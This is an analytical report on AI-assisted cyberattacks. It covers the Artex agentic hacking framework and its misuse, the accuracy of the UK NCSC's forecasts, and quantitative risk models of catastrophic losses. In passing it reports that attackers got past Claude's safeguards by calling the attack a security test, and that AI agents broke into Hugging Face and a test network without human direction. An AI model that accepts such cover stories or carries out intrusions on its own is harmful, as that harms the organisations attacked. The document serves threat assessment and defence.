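Novices can't correct an AI model's mistakes as easily as experts can. RAND, a US research institute, gave people hacking challenges to solve with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even with eight hours, participants almost never solved the harder ones, and RAND found no statistically significant improvement from using the chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

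The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, so a user no longer needed any to solve these puzzles. But no novices took part in the second test, where researchers ran the agent and stepped in when a process got stuck. Nobody was defending the targets, either. A beginner attacking a real company would have to choose a target, avoid getting caught and find a way to profit from the break-in.

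RAND also replaced older models with newer ones at the same time as it replaced chatbots with an agent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change. The reported costs may be slightly low, because in at least one case an agent saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The puzzles alone don't establish that, and RAND's first study is a reason for caution, because access to a capable model helped its participants very little. But within weeks, software appeared that did much of the work of setting up an agent.

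### Artex and similar frameworks

Artex is an offensive security framework that a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents try to carry it out. It works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes the bureau as saying that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

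The alert, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, also reports that attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI counts attempts, so the attackers could have entered the systems of far fewer customers.

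The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the code down on 8 October, but other people had copies. Researchers counted over 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites another count, which found 8,427 between June and late November, 7,596 of them for the first time after the takedown. The takedown therefore didn't stop the software from spreading, although some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers. The difference between the two totals isn't evidence of growth, because the larger one includes every panel seen over six months.

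On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools. It named no victims, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, so the AI in these cases acts less independently than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

CISA had already reported "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. Otto reports links between the frameworks and breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. Some failures that autumn did not involve AI, and some were not attacks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton,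 2026) notes that a run of outages in mid-November, including a nationwide halt to US flights, coincided with the FBI's first alert, but that no evidence connected them to Artex.

The best-documented government case in Europe is the attack on the European Commission. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it internally four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It first commented publicly on 19 November, after Politico had reported the attack. Its spokesperson said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it. An EU official told Politico that the tool was Artex, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

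The incident disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no sign of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, although Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission notified affected individuals. The Commission had disclosed breaches in January and March, before Artex existed. Attackers could evidently get in without Artex, so we can't tell from the October case how much difference the tool made.

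### How often attackers use AI-built exploits

Most of these attacks reuse old techniques. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC also saw no new weaknesses in the British cases.

There is some evidence of more advanced use. Italy's agency found that agents sometimes wrote malicious code during an attack to get past security tools. Greig also reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers had used Cairn, another framework, to break into several Asian universities, and that they allegedly discovered a zero-day in the process. If Amazon is right, attackers have begun to use AI to find new flaws, the kind of work that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. But defenders have found thousands of flaws with AI, compared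 with this one alleged zero-day.

### Two statements three weeks apart

On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November, the NCSC announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks that would have begun about two months before Martin's report.

The two statements are mostly about different things. The earlier one compares exploitation with the large numbers of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. The later one is about attackers who use AI on familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key. Logging in with such a key does not exploit a newly discovered vulnerability, so such attacks could multiply without the rise that experts were looking for. Incidents also take time to become public. The Commission took four weeks to acknowledge its own, so experts speaking in early November may not have heard about many of October's attacks.

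Neither statement gives a number of attacks. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) comes closer, with a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. Some compared October with October 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, so the figures can't be combined into one estimate. The firms also sell protection or insurance against hacking. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026) notes that not all security companies agree about the surge.

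According to the Reuters article, the consultancy Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had turned away from January to June. This figure is hard to interpret because a firm's refusals can grow much faster than demand. Suppose a firm can take 20 cases a month and usually receives 21, so it refuses one. If demand rises by a third, to 28, it refuses eight, an eightfold increase in refusals.

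The number of breaches probably rose in October, since firms in several countries noticed an increase at once. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. Reuters mentions that thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the same day as Sygnia's refusals, but the timing alone doesn't show that they needed AI.

### Why attackers were slow to use AI

A model first completed AISI's simulated company attack in April 2026, about five months before the rise the NCSC saw began. One explanation for the delay is that old methods still work. According to Martin, the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to pay for a zero-day search. This explains well why attackers have rarely used AI's most advanced abilities, but not why they waited to automate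 ordinary break-ins, since the same weaknesses existed before September and automation makes them less work to exploit.

Safeguards seem to delay attackers without stopping them, by pushing them towards weaker models and adding some inconvenience. The FBI found that DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common choice in the Artex installations that attackers controlled, partly because they showed no obvious reluctance when the user described the attack as a security test. Some attackers would presumably have used the best American models if they could have done so without restriction. But the spies of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards with a similar cover story, and the NCSC says some attackers buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

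Cost matters mainly for attacks on large numbers of small targets. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a criminal makes $2,000 from each successful break-in and succeeds against one target in a hundred, each attempt brings in $20 on average. The criminal then loses $65 per attempt at the higher price but makes almost $19 at the lower one. For a spy agency, or a gang hoping for a ransom of a million dollars, $85 is not an obstacle. Some attackers avoid paying at all. Amazon found groups that stole keys to AI services and used those services to search for more keys.

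A lack of skill probably held back many criminals. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks, but Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still working out how to use such tools. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Both accounts can be true, because a framework can supply the hacking knowledge and still be hard to install and run. RAND's results fit this, since its participants did badly when they had a chatbot but had to do the work themselves.

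Microsoft has found Chinese state-backed groups using Artex, even though the risk of detection should deter attackers who need to stay hidden. AI agents make many failed attempts, and the NCSC calls the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect. The groups may be relying on speed, since an alert is of little use if they already have privileged access by the time someone reads it. Commercial models carry a separate risk because the provider can read the attacker's requests, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in such detail. Attackers can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

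Finally, part of the delay may only be apparent, because earlier AI-assisted attacks may have gone unrecognised. A victim's logs record what an intruder did but not whether a person or a model chose each step. Artex is unusually easy to recognise because its name can appear in file names and in the labels it sends to servers. After the FBI published these signs, investigators could identify AI in attacks they would previously have attributed to people. Recognising more AI use would raise the number of attacks labelled as AI-assisted but not the total number of breaches, so if the increases in the Reuters survey are real, better recognition can't explain the whole change.

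### Which explanations predict a sudden change

Attackers' use of AI can catch up with its abilities suddenly if one event removes the same obstacle for many of them. A new framework can do this for attackers who lack skill, since anyone can download it the day it appears. A capable open-weight model without safeguards can also do this, because everyone gets access to it at once. The timing of Artex fits this pattern, since it was published in the summer and misused by August, and misuse rose markedly from September.

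The framework alone was probably not enough to cause the rise. HexStrike, which is on CISA's list, had been freely available since the summer of 2025 without a comparable rise. By 2026 attackers could combine such software with cheap models that were much better than before, and the NCSC attributes the growth to that combination. So a forecaster who watched only the frameworks might have expected the rise a year too early.

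Falling costs would usually close the gap more gradually, because each kind of target becomes profitable at a different price. But many small targets are alike, so a modest price cut could make thousands of them worth attacking at once. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber security agency, warned of "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become cheaply available.

If attackers avoid AI's advanced abilities because old methods work, their use of those abilities should grow slowly, since organisations fix old weaknesses one at a time. If they avoid them for fear of being detected, the pace is harder to predict. A framework that hid its activity well could quickly attract cautious spies, but the public might not learn about it for years. If investigators have trouble recognising AI use, the statistics should jump once they learn what to look for, without a similar jump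 in actual use.

The next abrupt change could come from hosted services, in which criminals pay someone else to run the software and the models. Gray expects these to let people who can't operate the tools themselves carry out such attacks, as similar services did for ransomware. The number of AI-assisted attacks may therefore grow in jumps, even if models' time horizons lengthen steadily.

Damage won't necessarily increase as much as the number of attacks, because people still do some of the work after a break-in. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* reports that some attackers have become too busy to collect their ransoms.

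## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's three assessments, and other official views

The NCSC began forecasting how attackers would use AI almost three years before it announced the rise of autumn 2026. It published assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, each looking roughly two years ahead. Most official warnings about AI and hacking include no probabilities, but the NCSC attaches standard probability phrases to its judgements, so we can score some of them.

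### What "highly likely" means

The phrases come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for analysts across the British government. Each phrase stands for a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
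| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" means close to even odds, though it is easy to misread as a small risk. "Unlikely" can also mean a higher probability than many readers would assume, such as 30%.

We can calculate Brier scores using the midpoint of each range. A "highly likely" judgement (85%) scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it does not. An "unlikely" one (30%) scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

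The NCSC's probability terms often change before they reach the public. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that Britain's critical infrastructure would face a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) opens by saying that the country "will likely face" such attacks, but "likely" means only 55–75% on the official scale. The headline of the NCSC's own press release left out the probability.

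### The judgements and their outcomes

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the projections to 2028. The table below gives the judgements for 2028 from the agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026.

| Made | Judgement | Probability | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
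|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | January 2026 | Unclear, as no public figures isolate AI's effect |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely (25–35%) | Before 2025 | No publicly known case by the deadline |
| January 2024 | Sophisticated uses stay limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources | Highly likely (80–90%) | About 2025 | Partly wrong |
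| January 2024 | Easier access for novices adds to the ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | January 2026 | Unclear |
| May 2025 | AI helps attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and such attacks increase | Almost certain (95–100%) | 2027 | Probably happened |
| May 2025 | More kinds of attacker get AI intrusion tools | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2027 | Happened |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers use AI automation for evasion and scale | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2027 | Happened for scale, with some evidence for evasion |
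| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | 2027 | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | 2027 | Depends on the reading (see below) |
| May 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance (0–5%) | 2027 | Has not happened |
| November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2028 | Open |
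| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely (80–90%) | 2028 | Open |

None of the judgements has clearly failed, but several were easy to get right. A forecast that attackers will use more AI, with no figure for how much more, could hardly have failed after 2024. The record is also too short to tell whether the NCSC's probabilities are accurate. If ten independent forecasts each had an 85% chance of coming true, all ten would come true about 20% of the time, so a perfect run would not show that 85% was too low. The NCSC's judgements also aren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes most of them more likely.

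The first judgement in the table, that AI would increase the volume of attacks, was stated confidently but is hard to score. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, out of 337 that needed its support, compared with 204 out of 429 the year before. The breaches survey was flat at 43%. These figures don't suggest a rising volume of attacks, although the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and October's reported surge came after both the deadline and the end of the review year. But the judgement could be true even if the total fell, because there might have been even fewer attacks without AI.

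Impact is also hard to measure. The review cites research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. It also describes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the company about £196 million directly. Neither figure shows how much of the cost is due to AI.

### The 2024 assumption of no breakthrough

The January 2024 assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period it covered. NCSC defined transformative AI as a system that transforms society, such as artificial general intelligence. It warned that such a breakthrough could significantly affect malware and the development of zero-day exploits.

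This makes every probability in the assessment conditional. Suppose an analyst gives an advanced attack a 20% chance without a breakthrough and 70% with one, and puts the chance of a breakthrough at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 35%. A reader who remembers only the 20% would underestimate the risk by almost half. The NCSC did not publish a probability for a breakthrough, so readers could not do this calculation.

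The assumption probably held until the forecast period ended in January 2026. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and sped up progress, but few people would say they had transformed society by the time the forecast ended. About three months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The NCSC had identified the right danger but had not included it in its probabilities.

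The 2025 assessment dropped the assumption and included the sentence "Technical surprise is likely", which means a 55–75% chance on the official scale. Anyone planning around the other judgements should have allowed for a wider range of outcomes, though NCSC did not explain which judgements a surprise would affect most.

### The uplift table

The 2024 assessment also estimated how much AI would help different attackers with different tasks by early 2026. Its grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

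| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
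| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

This part of the assessment is the most informative because it predicts differences instead of a general rise. The high grades for phishing fit Microsoft's later figures, which show people clicking on AI-automated phishing emails more than four times as often as on standard ones. The low grades for novices fit RAND's finding that chatbots gave inexperienced people no statistically significant help with hacking challenges. If anything, RAND's result suggests that "moderate" was too high a grade for novices who write exploits.

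The table's forecasts for skilled attackers were less accurate. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, including writing exploits, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast of minimal uplift in exploits and lateral movement. But Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, about four months before the two-year forecast period ended, so the table may have been right for most of that period.

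The NCSC was more clearly wrong about what would hold attackers back. It wrote that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" for effective use in cyber operations, and that only attackers with such data, expertise and money would benefit in sophisticated attacks. But the spies of 2025 and the criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations that summer used a commercial coding agent that anyone could rent, so they didn't have to train a model. The NCSC seems to have expected hacking to need specialised AI, but general models were good enough. It had partly allowed for this, calling it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

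By May 2025 the agency had a better account of how AI would reach criminals. It expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on available models and on AI-enabled penetration testing tools, then sell the result as a service. Penetration testers carry out authorised attacks to check a client's defences. A little over a year later, attackers were misusing Artex and similar frameworks, many of them first written for penetration testing. But the software was free to download, and hosted services for criminals were still mostly a prediction in the autumn of 2026.

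### Were fully automated attacks "unlikely"?

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC said the development of advanced attacks that run from start to finish without people was "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop".

"Development" could mean what AI can do or what attackers do with it. If it means what AI can do, the judgement was probably wrong, because two models took over the Zero Energy network without human guidance, although nobody was guarding the network.

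OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 with nobody directing them. A forecast that no fully automated attack would happen has therefore failed too, unless one argues that an attack using exposed passwords and ordinary flaws is not advanced enough to count.

The judgement looks more accurate if it refers to hostile attackers. That is the more natural reading, because the assessment is about the threat from states and criminals, and the sentence about skilled attackers staying involved directly follows the forecast. In the Artex cases, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. No criminal or spy is publicly known to have run an advanced attack from start to finish without this human involvement.

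On this reading the forecast is still open. "To 2027" could mean until the start of the year, less than four weeks away, or until its end, almost thirteen months away. The later deadline is a much harder test of the forecast, because attackers have free frameworks and open-weight models are improving. If an attacker runs such an operation in time, the NCSC will score 0.49 on this judgement, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50%. The original estimate could still have been reasonable, since events rated "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten.

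There was some reason for doubt in May 2025. AI models had only just completed their first expert-level task in AISI's tests, so a complete advanced attack was a long way off at the pace of progress then visible. But the assessment lacked a separate probability for what AI could do in tests. A company that read "unlikely to 2027" as a statement about what the technology could do would have been badly prepared for 2026.

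### Projections to 2028

Both probabilities from November 2026 depend on undefined terms. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that calls on a model while it runs, as the PromptLock prototype did, or any malicious code that a model helped to write. Under the second definition, the event may already have happened without anyone being able to tell. The deadline is also unclear. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives it as "before 2028", about fourteen months away, while the NCSC's press release gives two years.

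The ransomware judgement is a weaker prediction than the headlines suggest, because a single case would make it true. EconoTimes reports that the agency recorded more than 200 incidents connected with critical infrastructure in the year to May. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that about three-quarters of attacks on such infrastructure came from hostile states. That leaves perhaps 50 a year from criminals and others, or 100 in two years. If each had a 2% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real number of incidents could be higher, because Computer Weekly's figure of 200 covers only five months and only state-linked attacks.

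The NCSC's "highly likely" assessment is compatible with AI-powered ransomware remaining rare, and doesn't indicate how much damage it would do. States have attacked infrastructure without any reported help from AI. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The attack failed, but it could have cut power to 500,000 people. A similar attack that used AI-powered ransomware would presumably count as a case of what the NCSC predicted, even if it failed.

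An earlier NCSC forecast for 2028 seems to be coming true well ahead of time. Richard Horne, the agency's head, gave a lecture in 2026 at RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises the agency's view that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. By November the NCSC was describing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses. The lecture summary doesn't say how many attacks or victims would count as "at scale", so whether attacks have already reached that level is a matter of opinion.

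### From gradual improvement to step change

In 2024 the NCSC expected the threat to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. Its 2025 assessment was similar but more urgent. In 2024 it considered it highly likely that AI would make it harder for organisations to install fixes before attackers exploited the flaws. By 2025 the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and the agency was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. It also thought that keeping pace with the best AI models would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade.

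In a November 2026 speech, Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, and the agency went further in December after the Zero Energy results. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) largely abandons the agency's earlier view that change would be gradual. In it, Peter Haigh writes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

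"Step change" describes the jump on Zero Energy well, but the smaller rise on Irregular's FrontierCyber test suggests that ability itself grew less abruptly.

The agency's view of what kind of attack to expect has changed less. In all three years it predicted that attackers would mostly use AI to do familiar things faster and more often, and so far it has been right. In 2025 it did expect the most significant development to come from finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, but ABC News reports that in its 2026 review it considers AI more likely to improve existing tactics than to find entirely new vulnerabilities. The two judgements are consistent if the first is about what AI can do and the second is about what attackers will choose to do. Attackers still get in through old flaws, even though defenders have used AI to find thousands of others.

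Attackers' reliance on old weaknesses could change quickly. In the week before the review appeared, governments and companies rushed out security updates for two critical flaws, found with the help of AI, in a programming language used by 70% of websites. Attackers who get hold of such a flaw first would not need to rely on old ones.

### The Five Eyes alert and other official views

*The AI shift in cyber risk*, a June 2026 call to action signed by the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, put the timeline at months, not years. According to Martin, it said that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. The alert was too vague to score as a forecast, but its urgency was justified because six months later attackers had begun to use agentic frameworks widely and AI had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range.

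The NCSC signed the alert and then, in November, chose 2028 for its own projections. Both timescales can be right, because a transformation can start within months and take two years to reach a particular kind of target. But they leave an organisation unsure how soon it needs to act. The NCSC avoids this problem by recommending measures that are useful at any date, such as updating devices, limiting administrator access and backing up important data.

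The agencies in the alliance also emphasise different risks. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that attackers will be able to use newly discovered vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale than ever before. The British review gives more emphasis to old vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for years. An organisation that installs every fix promptly would be fairly safe according to the British account, but still in danger according to New Zealand's.

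The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups used AI. It was unsure whether this had made attacks more numerous or more severe, because the effect is hard to isolate. This conclusion is weaker than the NCSC's "almost certainly" of 2024, though it draws on two more years of evidence. The report also said that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, five months before OpenAI's agents got inside Hugging Face.

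In April 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) judged, like the NCSC, that AI would lower the barrier for attackers and improve their phishing. It thought that AI able to break into arbitrary systems on its own did not exist and was unlikely to in the near future. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, also assumed, as the NCSC had, that no significant breakthrough in large language models was close. Because the two agencies shared this assumption, their agreement gave readers less assurance than it seemed to. By 2026 Plattner was warning of an avalanche of attacks if autonomous ones became cheap.

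Officials and experts disagree most about whether AI favours attack or defence. In its 2026 review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The US National Academies, in their review, stress the attacker's advantage of needing to succeed only once. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, however, expects AI to help attackers more.

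These views are partly about different things. Chismon compares how fast the tools will improve, while the review describes who controls the systems on which both sides use them. The review also warns that defenders have to invest to realise their advantage. Britain has started investing. One pilot project, DROMOS, used AI to search government systems and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. A further £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs either side's tasks, so no test can yet settle the disagreement.

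If such programmes work, they could also make the NCSC's own forecasts fail, since a warning that leads people to fix their systems may look mistaken afterwards. The 2025 judgement about critical systems applied only if defences lagged or stayed the same, but the agency didn't state this condition for most of its other judgements.

### What classified sources hide

Each of the NCSC's assessments combines classified intelligence with academic, industry and public information. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The government published the conclusions but not the classified evidence behind them.

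The agency's forecasts may be better because it has secret evidence, including reports of attacks that victims never make public. In January 2024 it said that all types of attacker were using AI to some degree, a year before Google published its first detailed account of government-backed hackers using Gemini. Someone relying only on public reports in early 2024 might have underestimated how much attackers were using AI.

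But outsiders can't tell whether a correct forecast came from good intelligence, good reasoning or safe wording. They also can't check whether the published version is as strong as the secret one. The NCSC has reason to err towards warning, since people will forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed attack. "Highly likely" could therefore mean that the analysts put the probability at 85%, or that someone rounded up a lower figure.

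Secrecy can hide whether a forecast came true, as well as the reasons for it. If criminals use AI-powered malware against a British water company in 2027, the company may keep quiet about it, and only the NCSC and a few investigators may know how the malware worked. The agency would then be the main judge of its own forecast. Some years later, it could publish how many of its "highly likely" judgements came true and how it decided, which would let others check its accuracy without revealing any sources. The public assessments already contain enough dated judgements to start doing this.

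## Scenarios and risk models of catastrophic AI-enabled attacks

A single AI-powered ransomware attack on a British water company would fulfil the NCSC's forecast about critical infrastructure, but forecasts of catastrophe concern much larger losses. A reasonable threshold is $10 billion, roughly what the NotPetya worm cost in 2017. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, with direct costs of about £196 million, was far below that threshold.

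### Many attacks at once or one shared failure

Losses can pass $10 billion when many separate attacks add up, or when one failure spreads through something that many organisations share. The first risk is the subject of an August 2026 open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for a swarm of attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

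To see how the two kinds differ, suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance per year of suffering an attack that costs $10 million. If the attacks are unrelated, they hit about ten banks in a typical year and cost $100 million in total. The chance of more than 25 attacks in a year is below one in ten thousand. Now suppose all 1,000 banks depend on one supplier, and attackers have a 1% chance per year of taking it down, which would cost each bank $10 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the banks lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

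The shared failure would probably also cost more than $10 million per bank. Customers could not switch to a bank that still worked, and the firms that help victims recover would have to turn most victims away, as some did in October 2026.

### SaferAI's nine models

The non-profit SaferAI has tried to quantify the risk from individual types of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from hobbyists who send phishing emails to the most capable state agencies. Some of the models come in pairs that differ in target size, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims.

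Each model estimates a year's economic damage from four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The team estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and assuming that the attacker must complete all of them. If an attack has seven steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time. Using AI to raise one step to 90% increases the total only to 24%, while raising all seven to 90% increases it to 48%.

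The team first used data on past attacks to estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then estimated how they would change if the attackers' AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, the latter of which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. Nine security experts made these estimates for one of the risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover all nine risk models, the team also had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. Finally, the team drew many random combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

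In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time increased the expected damage. An AI that could reliably solve both tests would increase it much further. All four factors contributed to the increase. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100%. The language models gave lower estimates of these quantities than the experts did. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, although several of the attacks begin with phishing.

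The models also assume that every attacker makes full use of the AI, including abilities its developer tries to block. Real attackers were slow to do this, so the estimates are closer to a measure of what attackers could do with AI than to a forecast for a particular year.

### Which assumption drives the total

This example uses invented figures but has the same structure as SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies. Suppose 100 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is 100 × 200 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $200 million a year. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

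| Factor | Central value | Plausible range | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 80 to 150 | $160 million to $300 million |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 100 to 2,000 | $100 million to $2 billion |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% to 4% | $100 million to $400 million |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $250,000 to $1 million | $100 million to $400 million |

Doubling any factor doubles the total, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. Here that is the number of attempts, because a gang can run more copies of a program far more easily than it can recruit hackers. But the factors also affect one another. A gang that makes ten times as many attempts may run out of easy victims or of people to negotiate ransoms, which would lower its success rate or its income per victim.

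Modest changes also compound. If AI triples each gang's attempts, raises the success rate by half, attracts 20% more gangs and makes each successful attack 10% more costly, the total cost rises by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or almost six.

### Why rare losses dominate the sum

The example so far leaves out attacks that spread uncontrollably. Suppose one successful attack in 20,000 spreads as NotPetya did and costs $10 billion. This adds $10 billion / 20,000 = $500,000 to the average loss per successful attack, which doubles the expected loss to $400 million a year. Half of the estimate then depends on the assumption about that one rare attack.

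Past data are a poor guide to such an assumption. With 400 successful attacks a year, the $10 billion event happens about once in 50 years. An analyst with ten years of perfect records has an 82% chance of finding no such event, and would then estimate the average loss at $200 million a year, half the true figure. If the ten years included one, the estimate would be $1.2 billion a year, three times the true figure.

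The problem is worse if losses have no clear upper limit. If losses ten times as large are only five times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the expected total as the step before. The total then depends mostly on the largest loss the modeller considers possible. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) considered the risk of extreme losses to be growing already, before attackers made much use of AI.

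### Lloyd's payment-system scenario

Insurers have to estimate such losses despite the lack of data. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. In the scenario, businesses around the world can't trade normally, and economic output falls $3.5 trillion short of its expected path over five years. About half of the loss is in the United States ($1.1 trillion), China ($470 billion) and Japan ($200 billion). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* adds that the researchers estimated lost GDP in 107 countries at three levels of severity, the mildest of which costs $2.2 trillion.

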